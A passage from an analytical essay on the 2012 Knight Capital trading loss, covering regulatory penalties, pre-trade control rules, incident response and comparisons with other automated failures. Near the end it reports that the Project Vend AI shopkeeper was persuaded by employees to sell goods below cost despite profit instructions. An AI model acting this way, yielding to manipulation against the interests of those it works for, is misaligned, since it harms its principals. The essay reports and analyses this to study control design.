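Wrong data caused the October 2011 accident, and faulty software caused the one in August 2012. In both, a Knight system sent the market something that no one at the firm intended. A position limit connected to the systems that send orders would have applied whatever the cause. The lapse is worse because the written description continued to omit the desk for another nine months after the loss.

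### The chief executive's certificate

The rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls and procedures complied with it. In the certificate he signed in March 2012, he stated instead that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. This is a weaker claim, because a firm can have such processes and still not comply.

The SEC accepted that this was an unintended drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. He believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight complied. The chief executive knew when he signed that the written description was still being revised.

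The wording was a violation, but it probably made no difference on 1 August. With the correct wording, nine people would have sincerely certified something untrue. A certificate gives senior managers a reason to ask hard questions before they sign, and its value depends on whether they do. The review behind this certificate had never examined the router, so the signatures could add no assurance about it.

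### The penalty

In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first fine under the Market Access Rule. It also censured Knight, ordered it to commit no further violations, and made it pay for the independent consultant's review. The fine covered the breaches of the rule, the mismarked short sales, and the failure to arrange to borrow the shares. The SEC considered Knight's cooperation and the improvements Knight had since made when it accepted the settlement.

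The SEC found that Knight had violated the rules "willfully", which in US securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

The fine was 2.6 percent of the trading loss, so it can't have given Knight much more reason to improve its controls. When it was imposed, the firm belonged to KCG Holdings, and part of the fine fell on people who had owned GETCO in 2012. The fine was more useful in showing other brokers that the SEC would apply the rule to faults in a firm's own software and would look for controls at the last point before orders reached the market.

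### What supervisors ask now

The Market Access Rule still applies in the United States. Several faults that FINRA listed in December 2025 resemble Knight's. Some brokers exclude certain types of order, such as those for the closing auction, from their price controls, much as Knight excluded orders for the opening auction. FINRA calls such exclusions impermissible and recommends controls that apply to all orders in all trading sessions. Other brokers rely on several separate control systems without considering them together. Some cannot show that they did the annual review, for example because they have no list of the systems and thresholds they examined.

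FINRA also recommends testing whether hard blocks take effect when an order reaches the threshold. Knight might have passed such a test, since its reviewers did confirm that the existing controls functioned. FINRA's advice to examine whether the settings would stop erroneous orders "under different scenarios" goes further, because it starts from the possible errors. FINRA does not say how many firms have each fault, so its list shows that these problems persist but not how common they are.

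In the UK and the EU, the detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's MiFID II legislation on financial markets. The UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes. Unlike the US rule, RTS 6 names the limits that firms must have. It also requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. To stop a fault like Power Peg's, a firm would also need to block new orders.

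The FCA found in August 2025 that all ten firms it reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some first sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied the results. The weaknesses it found were in how firms managed these controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Some firms had no formal written procedure for installing algorithms, and some annual self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6.

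The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements. That number comes from the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request. The FCA's review relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, along with a request for data and meetings on particular points. The FCA does not report testing any of the controls by triggering them, and ten firms are a small sample, so the word "adequate" deserves some caution.

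The EU guidance comes closest to describing Knight's fault. ESMA wrote it after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 led European supervisors to jointly review firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had these controls but that their quality varied. ESMA (2026) describes the guidance as nonbinding, though the provisions of RTS 6 that it explains are law.

According to the ESMA briefing, the rules on algorithmic trading don't cover a router that only chooses where to send an order, but they do cover one that also splits orders into smaller ones, as SMARS did. Firms must in principle have five controls for each instrument they trade by algorithm: price bands, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits, and limits on how often a strategy may automatically repeat an execution.

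ESMA also considers limits on individual child orders insufficient. It expects firms to compare the cumulative volume or value of the child orders with the parent order, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Of the checks ESMA describes, this one would have stopped Power Peg most quickly.

The briefing also recommends that firms retest an algorithm after any material change, and suggests that this should include changes to how the algorithm divides or routes orders. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change, and repeats this warning for trading systems that use AI. Moving the cumulative quantity function in 2005 would clearly have been a material change to Power Peg. But the advice would have helped only if Knight had still counted Power Peg among its algorithms, two years after it had stopped using it.

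## Why people took 45 minutes to stop the router

No automatic control could stop Power Peg, so the orders continued until somebody at Knight stopped them. Staff had to notice the problem, judge that it was serious, and know which system to shut off, and Knight had given them little help with any of this.

### Alerts and messages

An alert is a signal designed to make a particular person act. It has to reach somebody on duty, interrupt them, and give them enough information to respond. A message may contain the same facts and do none of this. Unlike a smoke alarm, a log entry that records a kitchen temperature of 90°C is only a message, and people may not read it in time to stop the fire.

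From about 8:01 until the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails, an average of one every 55 seconds. They referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails concerned Retail Liquidity Program (RLP) orders meant for trading before the opening, which were separate from the 212 orders that later caused the trouble. The SEC found that Knight had not designed e-mails of this type as alerts, and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

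The SEC did not explain why these early orders produced errors rather than a flood of trades. Perhaps Power Peg could run only during normal trading hours, so the eighth server rejected any order that called it before the market opened.

The e-mails named the right router and the right function almost an hour and a half before the opening, but their wording may have been unhelpful. Knight had retired Power Peg in 2003, so anyone who remembered it would have expected it to be disabled. Readers had to work out for themselves that orders were calling it at all, which was the worrying fact. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes the period after 8:01 as a time when things were going well, which suggests that the insiders behind that account never noticed the e-mails.

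Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique of the SEC's order by an engineer who works on large websites, asks whether staff had received such e-mails before and whether they trusted them. It also asks whether the SEC would have written differently about one e-mail, or 10,000. These are fair questions, because the significance of the 97 e-mails depends on how many arrived on a normal day. If staff usually received 2,000 error e-mails in a morning, another 97 would hardly have stood out.

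Knight could have set up an alert that counted the e-mails for each error and paged a technician after the tenth. At the average rate, the page would have gone out at about 8:10, leaving 80 minutes to repair the server. A high volume of other errors would not have mattered much, since an error about a function Knight had retired nine years earlier should never have occurred. The SEC held that a procedure for including these e-mails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event. The e-mails would still have been useful after 9:30, because a search of the morning's mail for "SMARS" would have turned up the name of the faulty function, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

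### The first half-hour

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, so the 45-minute delay was not due to a failure to notice the problem. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some Knight employees and New York Stock Exchange officials saw the erratic orders in the minutes after the opening and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The employees spoke anonymously, but the exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said publicly that it had contacted Knight "within minutes".

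The same article compares the exchange's trading volume that morning, in all stocks, with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute, when the trouble was easy to miss. By the third minute it was 116 percent above average, and the trouble was very hard to miss. Volume peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average, then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15.

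Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault, and SMARS stayed connected to the market while the team looked. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cites two unnamed people who said staff went through eight sets of software before they found the cause. The two people may have been thinking of the eight servers. They also said the old software multiplied trades by a thousand, which does not match the SEC's description of an endless series of orders.

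*The Knight Capital Disaster* is more specific, though still second-hand. It reports that staff first suspected the trading algorithms and shut off the new and experimental ones, but left the RLP running. Debug logs, which programs keep for their programmers, later showed that orders were leaving the trading servers correctly and that SMARS was filling them many times over. If this is right, staff first worked on systems that were working properly, and narrowed the search by comparing what entered the router with what left it, which no control at Knight did automatically.

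### Removing the good code

Once staff suspected SMARS, they removed its new code from the seven servers that had it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they hoped to keep trading on a version they knew to be good. The SEC found that removing the code made the problem worse.

1. At 9:30, seven servers had the new code and handled RLP orders correctly. Only the eighth server ran Power Peg.
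2. Staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers. This restored the previous version of SMARS, which still contained Power Peg and its broken count.
3. The programs that sent orders to SMARS had not changed. They continued to set the flag to "yes" on RLP orders.
4. The old code treated that flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, so an RLP order could now set it off on any of the eight servers.

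If SMARS divided the orders evenly among its servers, one in eight new RLP orders would have gone to a faulty server before the change, and all of them after it.

Programmers call this kind of reversal a rollback. It works when the old version is sound and still compatible with the rest of the system, and neither was true here. To return safely to the arrangement of 26 July, Knight also had to stop the sending programs from setting the flag. Even then, parent orders already in Power Peg might have continued until somebody restarted the servers.

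Staff may have come close to finding the cause while they were uninstalling the new code. Anyone who went through all eight servers would have found nothing to remove on the eighth. The public record does not show whether somebody checked that server, or whether a script did the work and skipped it.

The SEC did not say when the rollback took place or how much of the loss it caused. Its count of 212 orders is also hard to reconcile with its account of the rollback. It said Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, but it also found that the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Either some of the 212 were still waiting to reach the seven servers, or the SEC left the later orders out of that total.

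In the text that Durden reproduced, Nanex interpreted the drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52 as restarts. The drops could be traces of the rollback, since replacing code on a server usually involves a restart and volume peaked at 9:58, soon after the second drop. This evidence is suggestive at best, because staff were reportedly also switching off trading algorithms, which would have briefly reduced trading too, and nobody at Knight has publicly confirmed a restart at either time.

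### Who stopped the orders

No reliable account names the person who ordered the stop. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported two days later that Knight had not explained the delay even to its own staff. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says only that "the call was made" at 10:15 to shut down trading for the day.

HuffPost's *Book Review*, an article on Edgar Perez's *Knightmare on Wall Street*, makes the boldest claim: that nobody in Knight's data centre had the authority or the nerve to stop the program, and that the one man who could have, chief executive Thomas Joyce, was out of state after a knee operation. Joyce partly confirmed this, telling Flanagan (2014) in *Lifetime Achievement* that he was recovering at home when a colleague called with the news, and that his wife drove him to the office.

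Joyce's absence does not show that only he could stop the router. Flanagan gives no time for the call, and no source reports that Joyce ordered the stop. The review appeared on a platform where contributors posted their own work, and Perez wrote the book without access to Knight's management. The SEC had that access and did not mention a missing executive. It found that nobody had told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. A technologist without such instructions might well hesitate, even if he had formal authority.

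The time of the stop is also less certain than the usual "45 minutes" implies. HuffPost reported that staff stopped the program by 10:00 but trades continued for another 15 minutes. Nanex thought the program stopped just before 10:00, and the fall in volume after 9:58 fits both accounts. Perhaps Knight shut down most of the faulty servers at about that time and the rest by 10:15. In that case, the worst of the trading lasted about half an hour, and the average loss was closer to $15 million a minute than $10 million.

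Half an hour was still long by industry standards. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him, and Howard Tai of the research firm Aite Group said every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch. Neither man appears from the article to have worked on Knight's systems, so they could describe practice at other firms but not what Knight's staff faced that morning.

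### Stopping first or diagnosing first

Knight's staff did not know that one server was at fault, and at first they did not know that the fault was in SMARS. They needed a diagnosis before they could turn off the right server, and to stop the bad trades sooner they would have had to turn off much more. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) presents an imaginary class in which one student cannot believe that Knight took 45 minutes "to turn off the malfunctioning server". The student thinks people should be able to stop a bad trade as quickly as a musician stops a wrong chord, but a musician can hear which instrument is out of tune.

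The choice can be treated as a bet. Stopping first wastes money if there was no serious fault, while diagnosing first wastes money if there was one. Let *p* be the probability of a serious fault. If the fault is real, Knight has to stop the system sooner or later anyway, so the halt itself adds no cost. Stopping first is then the cheaper choice when

*p × loss per minute × minutes of diagnosis > (1 − p) × cost of a needless halt*

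The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The cost of a needless halt is unknown and has to be assumed. An assumed cost of $5 million is more than the group's average revenue per trading day in the second quarter, which was about $4.6 million, based on the quarterly total of $289 million that Popper also cites. An assumed cost of $20 million allows for customers who leave and do not return.

If diagnosis takes ten minutes and a halt costs $5 million, stopping first and diagnosing first have the same expected loss when *p*, the probability of a serious fault, is 5 ÷ 105, or just under 5 percent. The table gives the probability above which stopping first has the lower expected loss.

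| Time needed for diagnosis | Needless halt costs $5 million | Needless halt costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33% | 67% |
| 5 minutes | 9% | 29% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 17% |
| 45 minutes | 1% | 4% |

Staff may reasonably check for a serious fault before stopping the router if the check will take no more than a minute. But if they have no idea how long it will take, a small chance of a serious fault is enough to justify stopping the router.

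The table probably overstates the cost of the first few minutes, because losses tend to grow faster than positions. If Knight's loss grew with the square of the time, the first five minutes cost about $6 million, and the five minutes starting at 9:45 cost about $40 million. If a needless halt cost $5 million, stopping before investigating would have required a 47 percent probability that the halt was needed at 9:30, but only 11 percent at 9:45. Investigating briefly before stopping was defensible at the opening but became harder to defend as the morning went on.

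By 9:35 an account was far above its $2 million limit, the exchange had contacted Knight, and Knight was using new software for the first time. Anyone who knew all this would almost certainly have put the chance of a serious fault at one half or more, which is enough to justify stopping the router under nearly every assumption above. But the facts may have been spread among different people. Senior staff were watching the positions while technologists studied the software, and no public source describes how the two groups communicated.

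Staff could also have disconnected systems one at a time to find the source of the problem. If the positions had stopped growing when they disconnected SMARS, they would have known it was the source. Otherwise, they could have reconnected it and tried the next system. PMON's delays would have slowed each test, but the technologists would have lost little evidence by halting the router because the logs would have survived.

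Joyce later argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) that a kill switch should not shut down an entire firm over a problem in one trading area, and that there were things to consider before hitting "the big red button". His argument was self-interested but reasonable. SMARS handled only about a tenth of Knight's volume, so disconnecting it alone would have cost much less than closing the firm for the day. But Knight needed to consider those things before 1 August, because staff could not weigh them properly while losing millions of dollars a minute.

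### The case for the staff

Halting a market maker harms its clients. As designated market maker, Knight was responsible for keeping trading orderly in about 680 securities on the NYSE and its sister exchange NYSE MKT, according to Hedgeweek's *Knight Capital to resume NYSE and NYSE MKT designated market maker responsibilities* (2012). A former TD Ameritrade executive told Popper that large retail brokers would probably find alternatives to Knight but smaller firms might struggle to do so immediately.

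Many clients could bear the harm of a halt, since they had to manage without Knight that day anyway. HPPR's *Sharp swings in stocks renew concerns about computer trading* (2012) reported that Knight's clients, including retail brokers, had been told to send their orders elsewhere. GETCO took over the 680 securities for a week from 6 August, but the exchange had several days to arrange that, and a sudden halt at 9:35 would have given it no time.

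Staff also had a recent reason to suspect an exchange's systems. In May 2012, Knight lost $35.4 million on Facebook's first day of trading because the Nasdaq exchange did not register Knight's trades for hours. A technologist who saw unexplained positions might reasonably have wondered whether an exchange was misreporting them, in which case halting Knight's own systems would have been the wrong response.

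Kitchen Soap makes the broadest defence. It warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to think people should have foreseen what later became obvious, and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. As a test, it asks whether readers would think Knight more prudent if the same events had cost only $1,000. It also argues that people do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see, and that an investigation should find out why their actions made sense at the time.

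The rollback was a reasonable decision. Seven of the eight servers worked, so the installation appeared to have succeeded, and staff had reason to suspect the newest code in SMARS. As Kitchen Soap points out, returning to the last version that worked is a normal first step, and it would usually have been the right one. To know that it was dangerous, staff would have needed to know about the old flag, the broken count and the eighth server, and if they had known about the eighth server, they would already have found the fault.

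Confusion about the fault is not a strong defence for leaving the router connected. Staff did not need to understand the fault to see that the positions were too large, and the exchange called Knight long before the outcome was known. The delay looks bad even without hindsight, although much of the blame belongs to whoever should have decided beforehand when to disconnect.

Kitchen Soap also objects that the SEC's order only compares Knight's conduct with the rules and leaves out whatever staff did well. The order does not explain which signals led staff to the rollback, what they had seen in similar incidents, or how they finally found the fault. No independent body investigates trading failures the way the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, so these questions may never have public answers.

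*The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the engineer who installed the update still worked at the merged firm in 2016, while every manager above him, up to the chief technology officer, had resigned or lost their jobs. If that is true, the firm seems to have held management responsible as well.

### The guidance that Knight lacked

The SEC faulted Knight for having no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, rather than faulting its technologists for not finding the bug sooner. It held that the technologists should have had clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The settlement required Knight to hire a consultant, whose review would cover the firm's procedures for responding to incidents.

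Kitchen Soap replies that nobody can prescribe how to diagnose a fault, because engineers do it through practice, intuition and improvisation. That is true, but the SEC was asking for a rule about when to disconnect, which can be short. Knight could have told its staff: "If the 33 Account exceeds ten times its limit and nobody can explain why within one minute, the senior technologist on duty disconnects SMARS without anyone's approval."

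At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached $20 million, ten times its limit, in about eight seconds. If it had then taken three minutes for the screen to catch up, someone to ask what was happening and the technologist to act, Knight would have stopped the router at about 9:33 with positions of roughly $440 million. It would have lost about $30 million, assuming the same ratio of loss to position as in the actual event.

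## The same questions asked of other automated failures

Some of the causes of Knight's loss, such as the reused flag and the missed server, may never occur together again. Other failures help to show which of Knight's weaknesses are common. Four questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. Could the system tell when its task was done?
2. Did anything record its exposure, meaning how much it had bought, sold or spent?
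3. Could a limit stop the system automatically?
4. Who could override the limits or stop the system?

Power Peg could not detect when an order was full, and the Knight systems that recorded the positions could not block its orders. On this diagnosis, Knight lacked connections between its systems more than it lacked information. Another case supports the diagnosis if a missing connection let the harm grow or a working one contained it, and counts against it if the harm happened despite working connections.

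### A runaway buying program in Shanghai

On 16 August 2013 a trading system at Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, sent the Shanghai Stock Exchange a flood of orders to buy shares for the broker's own account. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, put the orders at 23.4 billion yuan and the completed purchases at 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, the orders arrived between 11:05 and 11:07 a.m., and the main share index rose to 5.96 percent above its previous close. Everbright's position therefore grew by roughly $10 million a second, about four times Knight's average rate.

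The CSRC blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in Everbright's arbitrage system, which traded on small price differences between related investments. A program call makes another piece of code run, so the first phrase suggests that code ran when it should not have, or ran in the wrong way. That would also describe Power Peg's activation. NAFMII (2013), a Chinese association of financial institutions, reported that the first official check had found a design flaw and no human error.

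Accounts of the event often say that a function for resending unfilled orders ran out of control. This is plausible because each of Everbright's orders bought what was available at the five best prices and cancelled the rest. More than two thirds of the value ordered went unfilled, so such a function would have had plenty to resend. The CSRC's statement is too brief to confirm the claim or rule it out.

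The failed quota control is better evidence for a comparison with Knight. Everbright evidently meant to limit how much the system could buy, and the limit failed. Only Everbright could block orders for more than the firm could afford. The exchange explained that it and the clearing house control sales in advance because they know which shares each investor owns, but leave the control of purchases to brokers and custodian banks, which know how much money the investor has.

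Each order was for between 100 and 996,900 shares and complied with the exchange's rules on price and quantity. As at Knight, the problem was the total. Knight's router sent far too many orders, which largely caused the strange prices. The exchange saw the two failures as less alike because it classed Knight's as one of wrong prices, which exchanges can detect more easily than wrong quantities, but the SEC's findings do not support that distinction.

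The exchange traced the orders to Everbright at 11:06 and contacted the firm a minute later. The people it reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain them, and Everbright did not report until noon that its trading system might be at fault. The headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that staff had no working kill switch.

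The penalties are a poor guide to how serious the software fault was. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) gives the fine as 523 million yuan ($85.5 million), and its headline attributes the fine to insider trading, not to the software. The CSRC also banned four former executives from the securities industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013).

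Everbright is the closest match to Knight and supports the diagnosis. However, the only evidence about its limit is three words from the regulator, which could describe a check that was missing, disconnected or wrongly programmed.

### Circuit breakers that staff lifted

Goldman Sachs had a limit that could stop its orders automatically, but staff switched it off. On 20 August 2013, four days after the trouble in Shanghai, Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced orders in less than an hour to US options exchanges, which trade contracts giving their owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman kept a list of internal offers that should have gone to an exchange only when a customer's order matched them. The SEC (2015) found that after the bank introduced new trading software, a configuration error caused these offers to go out as live orders, all priced at $1, without the required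 match. Knight's router had instead lost the check for when to stop sending orders.

Goldman's circuit breakers blocked outgoing orders when the message rate passed a certain level. Staff lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the settlement on the legal blog SEC Actions. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that an employee in a monitoring unit called Mission Control lifted them because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the breakers, and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand it.

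A message-rate limit measures only how fast messages are sent, so the employee may have thought the blocks were false alarms. He may also have wanted to let cancellations through, since Goldman had begun canceling the bad orders before the opening. If the circuit breakers did block cancellations, that was a design flaw.

Goldman's price checks were also too loose before the opening. The SEC found that the price bands Goldman used during regular hours would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Knight had a similar gap because its price band did not cover orders for the opening auction.

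About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening, and Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million. It lost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. An exchange can easily recognise thousands of options orders at the same wrong price, but most of Knight's trades were at fairly ordinary prices, so they stood. Goldman's smaller loss was therefore due more to the exchanges' rules than to its own controls.

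The SEC fined Goldman $7 million under the Market Access Rule. It also criticised how the bank monitored and limited its use of capital, although this played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated that use only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to shut off orders above its threshold. At the average pace of Knight's router, positions could have grown by about $4.4 billion between two calculations.

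The Goldman case is partly evidence against the diagnosis. Unlike Knight's limits, Goldman's circuit breakers were connected to outgoing orders, but this did little good because an employee could remove the block on his own judgment. Goldman's capital threshold, however, was like Knight's in having no such connection.

### A mistyped basket in London

Citigroup's failure began on 2 May 2022 with a mistake by a trader at its London securities firm. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The order-entry system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, at roughly $7,700 each, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

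The trader checked a figure that should have shown the basket's value. But a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the index price. The result, −58,000,000, was the number the trader expected.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode with one click. The hard blocks, which no trader could override, cancelled 58 orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

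| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check stopped the remaining orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's trading algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket after 14 minutes. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Its sales averaged about $1.7 million a second, while Knight's positions grew by $2.5 million a second, so Citigroup's total was smaller mostly because the trader stopped the selling sooner.

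The Citigroup trader stopped the orders because a screen showed the desk's exposure. At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing them, the trader checked it, expecting a long position of $1.075 billion, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader found the mistake in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10:30. Senior staff at Knight had also seen strange positions on a screen, but they did not know where the positions came from, whereas the Citigroup trader had just placed the order and could cancel it.

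The staff responsible for monitoring the orders did worse. Six minutes before the mistake, the usual team had handed over to another desk because of planned leave. That desk failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and phoned other trading desks to ask why the market was falling. Another team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and tried again four hours later.

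Citigroup's hard blocks in London capped each order at $2 billion but did not cap the total value of a basket, so a basket of 349 orders could have reached nearly $700 billion without being blocked. Its New York desk had used a hard block on total basket value since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup installed one there eleven days after it.

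The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, fined Citigroup separately, bringing the total to £61.6 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticised the firm for testing its algorithms one system at a time and never testing how an order passed through several. Knight's reviewers had likewise confirmed that individual controls worked but had not examined what happened between them.

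The Citigroup case mostly supports the diagnosis. The hard blocks immediately stopped more than half of the basket, while the soft blocks gave warnings but stopped nothing. However, the trader had the true total on the screen before trading began and still approved it, which counts against the idea that Knight only needed to show its staff better information.

### A sell program with a definite end

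The program at the centre of the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 had a working stop condition. A mutual fund company used it to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that gain or lose value with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold them all in about 20 minutes and then stopped. In the middle of that period, the price of the contract fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

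The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to the summary printed in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If volume doubled to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000.

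That rule works when high volume means plenty of willing buyers. On 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program sold faster as volume rose, although few traders wanted to keep what they bought. Unlike Power Peg, which did not respond to the results of its trades, this program responded to the market in a way that could make the trouble worse. The same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using methods that took account of price and time.

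How much the program contributed to the crash is in dispute. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contract trades, objected that the seller made less than 5 percent of all sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and that it made more than half of its own sales while prices were rising. The official figures are consistent with the second claim, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom.

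The 5 percent figure is less informative, because it counts every contract that the high-frequency traders passed back and forth. The CFTC and SEC staff also looked at fundamental traders, those who wanted a lasting change in their holdings. In the 13 minutes from the start of the program to the low, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts made up over two fifths of that selling and exceeded the gap between the two sides. Without them, purchases might have slightly exceeded sales, though other traders would also have behaved differently. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market.

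Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and that a large enough sell order can trigger a crash. The official account drew in part on their early results, so the two are not independent. The argument continued in 2015, when US authorities accused the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao of manipulating the futures market. CME Group (2015) responded that its own analysis and that of regulators had found that the futures market did not cause the crash.

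Automatic stops helped the futures market but harmed the stock market. CME's system halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. In the stock market, many firms' trading systems paused when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm, but together they removed so many buyers and sellers that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

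The flash crash is evidence against the diagnosis as a general explanation of automated failures. The selling program kept an accurate count and stopped when it should have, but according to the official account it still did serious harm. In Leveson's terms, its process model left out the price. However, the company meant to sell all the contracts and could presumably have cancelled the rest at any time, so the case has little bearing on how to stop unintended trades.

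### A shop that sold below cost

A language model that ran a small shop is a different test, because it had both a record of its money and instructions that gave it a reason to avoid losses. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could research products, contact wholesalers, talk to customers, set prices and keep notes. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

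Claudius lost money anyway. It sold goods below cost and gave discounts, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reported. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

A balance is a poor test of whether to make a particular sale. Suppose a shop starts with $1,000 and sells items for $6 that cost it $10. It loses $4 on each, so it can make 250 sales before it runs out of money and breaks the bankruptcy rule. To refuse the first bad sale, it has to compare the price with the cost. The rule was also just a sentence in the instructions, so it worked only if the model followed it. Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account similarly depended on somebody remembering it.

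Anthropic suspected that the model had lacked the right tools, so for the second phase it added some, including a customer relationship management system, and gave Claudius an AI "CEO". The shop became profitable, though people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic also switched to more capable models, so the better results cannot be credited to the tools alone.

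Project Vend supports the diagnosis's distinction between a record and a limit that can block an action. It is evidence against the idea that a system will stop losing money once it has a record of its losses. But it covers only one small shop run by a model from early 2025, and that model's mistakes are weak evidence about later models.

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a later experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees, includes a tighter instruction. One employee told an agent that it could buy one thing for under $5, which set both a stop condition and a spending limit. The agent asked for some ping-pong balls at $3. That offer was within the limit, but it does not show whether anything would have blocked a second purchase or a more expensive one.

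### The cases side by side

Knight, Everbright and Citigroup have the most in common. At all three, many orders passed their individual checks, but their total was far too large. The table includes only Project Vend's first phase, since Project Deal did not fail.

These cases are a biased sample for judging how well limits work. A limit that stops a faulty program in its first second rarely leads to a fine or a public investigation, so the published cases are mostly ones in which the limits were missing, too loose or switched off.

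| Case | Could it tell when its task was done? | What recorded its exposure? | Could a limit stop it automatically? | Who could override or stop it? | Knight diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | No, its count no longer worked | The 33 Account and PMON | No limit on the total could | Staff, without instructions on when | – |
| Everbright, 2013 | Unclear | Unclear inside the firm; the exchange saw the purchases within about a minute | A quota should have, but failed | Staff, reportedly by pulling the plugs | Supports |
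| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | No, it sent offers that had no matching customer order | A capital calculation every 30 minutes | Yes, a limit on the message rate | Staff, who lifted the limit | Partly against |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Yes, but the total was wrong | A screen of the desk's exposure | Yes for single orders, no for the basket | The trader, except for hard blocks | Mostly supports |
| Flash crash seller, 2010 | Yes | Its count of contracts sold | Only the exchange's five-second pause | Presumably the seller | Against |
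| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | The task had no fixed end | The shop's balance | A bankruptcy rule in its instructions, with no known automatic block | Presumably Anthropic's staff | Mixed |

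## Did the loss come from too little knowledge or too much authority?

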